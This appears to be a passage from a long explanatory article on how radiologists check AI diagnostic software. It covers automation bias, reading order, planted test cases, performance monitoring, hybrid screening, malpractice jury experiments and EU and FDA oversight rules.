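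With boxes on the abnormal X-rays, radiologists missed 21% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, down from 33% without boxes, although those cancers had no box themselves. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes make the marked X-rays easier and so leave more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, when the readers had already seen each X-ray three times. The researchers also analysed only five radiologists reading four cancers that the AI had missed, which makes 20 readings per session, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings. In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, two of the three readers also did slightly better on unmarked nodules when boxes were on the screen.

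Neither change adds a step to the reading, but deleting the AI results would prevent a department from checking later how often the software was wrong. The department could keep the results in a separate quality file, though the radiologists in the experiment might have behaved differently if they had known about such a file.

Kottler wants software to go further and give an explanation and a confidence score with each result. An explanation can help a radiologist reject a false mark, for instance by showing that the software reacted to the edge of a rib. It is much less useful when the software misses something, because there is no finding to explain. At most, the software can list which parts of the image and which diseases it assessed, which would remind the radiologist that, for example, nobody has yet looked at the lymph nodes.

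### A fixed search list

A checklist gives the radiologist a set of places to inspect regardless of what the AI has marked. On a chest CT, it might include the lymph nodes, bones, thyroid and upper abdomen. It is mainly meant to catch findings the software isn't designed to detect and to keep the radiologist from ending the search once the marks have been checked.

In the Aachen eye-tracking experiment, readers using a form with listed findings looked less at parts of the image that the form didn't cover. This is a reason to list what the software leaves out instead of what it already looks for.

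A British lung screening trial tested a simpler instruction, with radiographers (the staff who take the images) in place of software. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, the radiographers marked nodules on CT scans, and the radiologist reviewed those nodules and then searched for more. Radiologists' mean sensitivity rose from 77.5% when they read independently to 90.8% when they used the radiographers' marks, and their reading time fell from 9.1 minutes to 7.2. False detections rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

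Reading time can therefore fall even when radiologists are required to search the scan themselves after checking the marks. But the higher sensitivity includes nodules that radiographers had already marked, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists searched for the rest. The radiologists may also have been more willing to search after a colleague, whose mistakes they could imagine, than they would be after software with a long record of being right.

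### Giving the reader and the AI different work

In all the arrangements so far, the radiologist and the AI examine the same images for the same disease. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argue that this is a mistake and that the two should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises three versions of their proposal. The AI can prepare the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can interpret the images first, then have the AI write the report and suggest follow-up. Or the department can divide the cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both.

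Their main argument is that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI, so they follow it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a reader and an AI tool reliably catch each other's errors. If either the radiologist or the AI does each task alone, neither can mislead the other. In the first two versions, a radiologist still searches every scan without AI marks, but she loses the AI's help with cancers she would have overlooked.

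Rajpurkar told Orenstein that dividing the cases was the most promising approach. It is also the only version in which no human reads some of the scans. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject because he cofounded a2z Radiology AI, which develops software to detect many conditions in one scan. He also said that results might differ with such broader systems, because the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools. He and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their models in hospitals.

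A Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a version of case allocation on past mammograms. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that on more than 40,000 examinations this would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*.

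The best measure of confidence that Verboom and colleagues tried was entropy. If the AI gives a woman a probability *p* of having cancer, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This uncertainty score is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0.08 when *p* is 1%. It depends entirely on the AI's own estimate, so if the software wrongly puts a woman's chance of cancer at 1%, the score will show near certainty.

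AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman in the study whose mammogram one radiologist rated 1 (negative) and the other rated 4 (suspicious). She was recalled, and the calcifications in her breast turned out to be an in situ cancer. The AI would have classified her mammogram as normal and its prediction as certain, so no radiologist would have read the mammogram.

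Her case doesn't settle the argument. One of the two radiologists had also missed the cancer, some in situ cancers never become dangerous, and the detection rate did not change, so the hybrid routine found about as many extra cancers as it lost. But the routine removes any chance of a human catching a mistake that the AI makes with confidence. Langlotz told Orenstein that he could accept the lack of a human check for screening examinations that are almost certainly normal, but that in detection and triage the AI works best when a person judges its results. Kottler objects that patients do not want care from an AI acting alone.

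A department could have radiologists read a random sample of the examinations that the AI passes, but the sample would have to be very large. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. At that rate, a radiologist who read 5,000 such mammograms would probably find one cancer or none.

### Training on errors and planted cases

Ten radiologists who each encounter about three AI misses a year could pool them and study up to 30 together, but only those that someone noticed. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* argues for teaching with real images on which the AI succeeded or failed, because large studies rarely show readers what the AI's errors look like. Four half-hour sessions a year, spread over 5,000 mammograms, would take less than 2 seconds per mammogram.

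Teaching radiologists what the software tends to miss may bring only a modest benefit, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. A radiologist who knows that the software misses architectural distortions still has to keep searching for them through the next 1,000 normal mammograms.

Planted cases would test whether a radiologist keeps looking for cancers the AI missed. The department would add old examinations to her worklist, each with a proven cancer that the AI missed, and tell her afterwards which they were. If she reads 5,000 examinations a year and one in 200 is planted, she would get 25 planted cases, which would take about 13 minutes in total at 30 seconds each. She would catch about 18 of them if she found the AI's misses at the rate of the Nottingham readers without AI, and about 10 at their rate with AI. That difference is large enough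 to notice, whereas with only three real misses a difference would hardly ever be noticeable.

The planted cases would also nearly double the number of cancers she sees, from 30 a year to 55. As in the Karolinska experiment, this could make her more likely to recall women, both with and without cancer. The department would need to ensure that no planted case triggered a letter to a patient. It would also need to supply convincing earlier images, or she would soon learn to recognise the planted cases.

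### Comparing AI output with reports

Hospitals can also check afterwards how well the AI performed, but few seem to do so systematically. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, report interviews from April to June 2024 with 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring any AI, because many of their projects were still in early trials. The most common method was to compare AI results from old cases with the radiologists' reports by hand, treating the reports as correct. Only one radiologist described using language software to extract diagnoses from reports automatically.

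Some departments give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. Radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues complained that this adds work, and one said people tend to click only when the AI is wrong. Another had monitored AI without pay or recognised working time, and a third said the vendor hadn't suggested a way to monitor its product. The interviewees were chosen for their experience of AI or interest in it, so ordinary departments may monitor AI even less.

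Even a perfectly organised comparison of the radiologist's and the AI's findings can't reveal a clot that both missed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) sorts 53,880 CT scans, which were checked for clots in the lung arteries, into four groups by whether the radiologist and the AI each found a clot. The table shows what a department could learn from each group.

| | AI finds a clot | AI finds nothing |
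|---|---|---|
| Report names a clot | Probably a correct mark | Probably an AI miss that the radiologist caught |
| Report names no clot | A false mark, or a clot that the radiologist wrongly dismissed | A healthy patient, or a clot that both missed |

If the radiologist and the AI disagree about a scan, someone can look at it again and decide who was right. But nothing prompts a second look at scans where neither found anything. When disease is uncommon, the great majority of scans fall into this group, so rereading them all would mean repeating most of the department's work.

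Worse, the comparison makes the AI look better as radiologists become less careful. Suppose 100 patients have clots, the AI flags 90 of them, and radiologists confirm all 90. If the radiologists also find 7 of the other 10, their reports identify 97 patients with clots, and the AI seems to have a sensitivity of 93% (90 out of 97). If they become complacent and find only 4 of the 10, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. If they find none, it reaches 100%, although the AI still misses 10 of the 100 patients.

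To find abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed, a department needs evidence that depends on neither the AI nor the original report. In screening, interval cancers provide this evidence, but only after a year or more. A colleague could also reread a random sample without seeing the AI output or the first report. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1 to 3% of chest X-rays in a mix similar to everyday practice, so 1,000 rereadings might produce 10 to 30 disagreements for a third person to settle.

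Chow and colleagues also describe automatic methods that don't need a correct diagnosis for each case. One compares the software with two similar programs, though this can't reveal findings that all three miss. Another tracks the AI's output over time. If the share of scans it marks falls from 10% to 6% in the week after a scanner upgrade, someone should investigate.

A department that asks its radiologists to read each scan before looking at the AI's prediction could use the viewer's logs to check whether they do. The logs in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* recorded whether each of 148 radiologists had already opened a scan when the AI alert arrived, and whether they moved the cursor over the AI's prediction to view it.

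### A routine for one CT department

Suppose a department uses lung nodule software on chest CTs. Each scan takes 300 seconds to read unaided, and each radiologist reads 3,000 a year. The department decides to delay the AI output and also adopt the measures that take less time. The table shows the average number of seconds each step would add per scan.

| Step | Seconds added | Where the figure comes from |
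|---|---|---|
| Search every slice and enter the findings before any marks appear | 5 | Assumed time for entering them |
| Go through a short list of areas the software doesn't cover | 15 | Assumed |
| Switch on the boxes and judge each one | 41 to 78 | Hsu's experiment and the meta-analysis |
| Look again before deleting a finding the AI didn't mark | 2 | Assumed: 10 seconds on one scan in five |
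| Read one planted scan per 200 | 2 | Calculated |
| Attend four half-hour sessions a year on the AI's errors | 2 | Calculated |

The routine adds 67 to 104 seconds per scan, or 22 to 35 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 20 scans. If the software also measures the nodules and drafts the report, saving 45 seconds per scan as in the earlier example, the net increase is 7 to 20 minutes a day.

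The change would be bigger for a department that already shows the marks from the start. In the two experiments that Ewals and colleagues reviewed, it added 73 or 129 seconds per scan and raised sensitivity by about 2 percentage points. Such a department might prefer to keep the marks on and require a search after radiologists check them, as in the British trial with radiographers, though the marks may influence that search.

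With the full routine, the radiologist reading the former smoker's CT would probably note the 7 mm nodule in her own search, and the list would lead her to the enlarged lymph node. When the boxes appeared, she would confirm the nodule and dismiss the vessel. Finding the 9 mm nodule that the AI misses would still depend on her first search, unless the department had learned from the sessions on AI errors that the software tends to overlook nodules against the lung lining and had added that area to the list.

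## How do liability and regulation affect the way radiologists check?

The routine for the CT department would take each radiologist up to 35 minutes a day. A department might still accept it because a patient harmed by a missed finding can sue, and a court may then ask how the radiologist used the AI.

In the United States, malpractice law holds the doctor accountable whether or not she used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals can share the liability, but Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the journal that software companies usually face little legal risk.

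### A bleed that the AI found and the radiologist rejected

Sheppard is one of the researchers behind *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 282 adults acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a head CT to check for a brain bleed, which the usual clot-dissolving drug can make worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

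The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the two-reading version. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

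The second radiologist missed the bleed twice and did no better for the patient, so the participants were apparently judging how the radiologist worked. The experiment doesn't show which part of the work mattered to them, because the two-reading version both added a reading and placed one before the flag. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would show whether participants valued the independent opinion or the extra effort.

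Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that the researchers invented a case because most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and those that reach court take years. An invented case also lets researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real lawsuits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of work can change how people assign blame.

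The study is poor evidence of how often radiologists would lose in court, because participants answered online, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Jurors in a real trial might also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI box around the bleed could make jurors even less forgiving, and that might outweigh any credit they give the radiologist for reading the scan twice.

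### When the AI misses it too

The same research group had already tested the reverse case, in which neither the AI nor the radiologist finds the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. A missed brain bleed was judged by 652 participants, and a missed lung cancer by another 682. The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each group to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

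| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and participants learned that half of its positive results are wrong | 49% | 73% |

When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants blamed the radiologist about as often as when there was no AI. For the brain bleed, 50% blamed her when the AI had missed it too and 56% when there was no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

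Information about the AI's error rates changed the brain bleed verdicts a great deal and the lung cancer verdicts much less. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said that people often think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right. Learning that it makes mistakes may make them more forgiving of a radiologist who contradicted it.

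That explanation fits less well when both the radiologist and the software missed the abnormality. In that case, a 1% error rate probably helped the radiologist because it made the software seem excellent and the bleed seem very hard to see. But that rate is a poor guide to how many bleeds the software catches, and a lawyer could truthfully quote it for software that misses half of them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 head CTs show a bleed, and the software misses 10 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy scans. It would give 941 negative results, of which 10, or about 1%, would be wrong.

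### What a cautious radiologist would do

In the brain bleed case, 73% of participants blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed the AI had found, and 50% blamed one who missed a bleed the AI had also missed. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits would therefore worry more about dismissing a correct mark than about overlooking something unmarked. But in the mammography experiments, readers needed encouragement to keep searching where the AI had marked nothing.

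The radiologist would also accept more of the AI's marks. Suppose she orders follow-up whenever she puts the chance of disease above 10%, a threshold she chose by weighing the cost of unnecessary follow-up against the risk of losing a lawsuit. If a flag raises her risk of losing from 56% to 73%, her threshold for flagged patients falls to just under 8%. The shift should be smaller in practice, because she also cares about the patient's health, and a missed bleed harms the patient just as much whether or not the software flagged it.

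Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too serious for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety and additional tests as a result. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) illustrates the same problem with the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor considers a harmless cyst but the AI rates as highly suspicious. Agreeing with the AI takes less work, even if the biopsy is unnecessary, because a doctor who overrules it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy.

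Reading first offers some legal protection, but it takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said each practice would have to weigh this trade-off for itself. Judging by the two lung nodule experiments that timed both orders of work, a department that switched from concurrent use to reading first for legal reasons would lose more time than it had saved.

It might also have trouble doing so for brain bleeds, because the radiologist can infer the AI's opinion from a scan's place at the top of the worklist before she opens it. To get an unaided first reading, the department would have to hide the alert from the person who is supposed to respond to it. The protection may not extend to cases the AI misses, since the *Nature Health* experiment tested only a case in which the AI was right.

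People other than American jurors also blame doctors for disagreeing with AI. In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the AI had recommended one or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

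Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when it hadn't. They rated the nonstandard dose 5.16 and 4.74, respectively. Ratings of either dose were thus about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, slightly more than the 0.3-point difference between the standard and nonstandard doses. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose about 6.1 when the AI had recommended it and 5.3 when it hadn't. Their ratings of the standard dose differed by only 0.2, which could be due to chance.

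People with medical training evidently still give a colleague credit for following AI. But the effect may not be the same size in radiology, because there is usually no recognised standard for a faint spot on a scan, as there is for a chemotherapy dose.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, concludes that physicians may use AI too little when their liability is moderate, because they fear being blamed. When their liability is high, they may use it too much, because AI developers then have more reason to improve its accuracy.

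### What radiologists say about responsibility

When the European Society of Radiology surveyed its members in 2018, 41% said the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% said the radiologist and the manufacturer would be responsible together (cited in Parikh and Lexa, 2026, *Radiologist burnout*). Most radiologists had not yet used such software at the time.

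Interviews in Glasgow suggest that experience can reduce the worry. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight radiologists before their hospitals began using AI to prioritise chest X-rays, and with seven at least five months afterwards. Liability was their main ethical and legal concern at first. Some were initially wary of overruling the software but soon became comfortable doing so. They said they knew the patient's history and could see earlier images, while the software judged each X-ray in isolation.

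The marks still led to extra work. One radiologist had asked for second opinions on young patients' X-rays that would otherwise have seemed normal, only because the AI had flagged them. Another had seen colleagues order CTs based on the AI report without looking long enough at the X-ray, and attributed this to low confidence among people who read few chest X-rays. Neither mentioned legal safety. The sample was small and, as Steel and colleagues note, included only one person who had refused to use the software.

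There is little direct evidence that radiologists order follow-up to protect themselves legally, although some readers in the Munich aneurysm experiment said they followed marks for fear of legal trouble. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein's group, radiologists followed false "Abnormal" labels more often when the labels stayed on file. If legal caution also explains that difference, it added about one CT for every 18 false labels.

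Doctors can also fear blame for agreeing with AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about colleagues relying on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One was unsure how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect a lawsuit.

In the 2022 European survey by Becker and colleagues, 35% of the radiologists who used AI for diagnosis mentioned it in their reports, and 44% recorded disagreements with it. Parikh and Lexa write that some radiologists now explain in the report why they rejected a false mark by the AI, which slows them down. A radiologist who accepts a mark, or agrees that a scan is normal, has no such explanation to write.

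### What the rules require of the human check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The system must also help that person remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

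These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 leaves the form of the check to manufacturers and hospitals. It does not state how much of a scan a radiologist must look at, or whether she must look before seeing the AI output. By contrast, when a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires in most cases that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

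Awareness alone may not achieve much, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more concrete measures. Organisations can require people to make a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, limit workloads so that they have time to think, and audit a sample of cases in which they agreed with the AI. They can also ask for a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. In radiology, accepting a mark would then require an explanation just as rejecting one does, but writing a reason for every normal scan would quickly use up the time saved.

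American device rules are more specific about how radiologists should use the software. The FDA classifies triage and detection software separately. Triage software may alert a radiologist to an urgent scan, but it may not mark a spot on the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue. Detection software may mark images, but it is not meant to replace a radiologist's review, and its labelling must describe the intended reading protocol.

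That protocol has changed over time. The FDA approved R2 ImageChecker in 1998 for a second look after the radiologist's initial reading. It later cleared Transpara, the software used in MASAI, for concurrent use. But MASAI's radiologists kept Transpara's marks hidden until they had read the images, so a programme can choose a more cautious order than the device's label requires. A radiologist can also read less carefully, because the label may assume a complete reading but doesn't specify how many slices or seconds make a reading complete.

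Professional guidance does not appear to set a minimum for how thoroughly a radiologist must view the images. The European Society of Radiology's 2025 recommendations on the AI Act, *Guiding AI in radiology*, cover human oversight, staff training, transparency and monitoring of devices in use. In an earlier joint statement, five radiology societies warned about automation bias.

A minimum standard for checking would be hard to write. A rule that every slice must appear on the screen is easy to verify from the viewer's logs, but a radiologist could comply by scrolling through 350 slices in a few seconds. A minimum reading time would penalise experienced radiologists who are fast and accurate, and others could meet it by leaving the scan open without reading it.

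For now, the closest thing to a minimum standard for checking is the general duty of care. Participants in the *Nature Health* experiment were told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". If most radiologists came to skim scans that the AI had labelled normal, skimming could become ordinary care. Tacconelli and colleagues note that American and German law now rely less on custom and more on what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. A court could therefore still find a radiologist negligent for skimming even if her colleagues did the same, but only after a patient had been harmed and sued.
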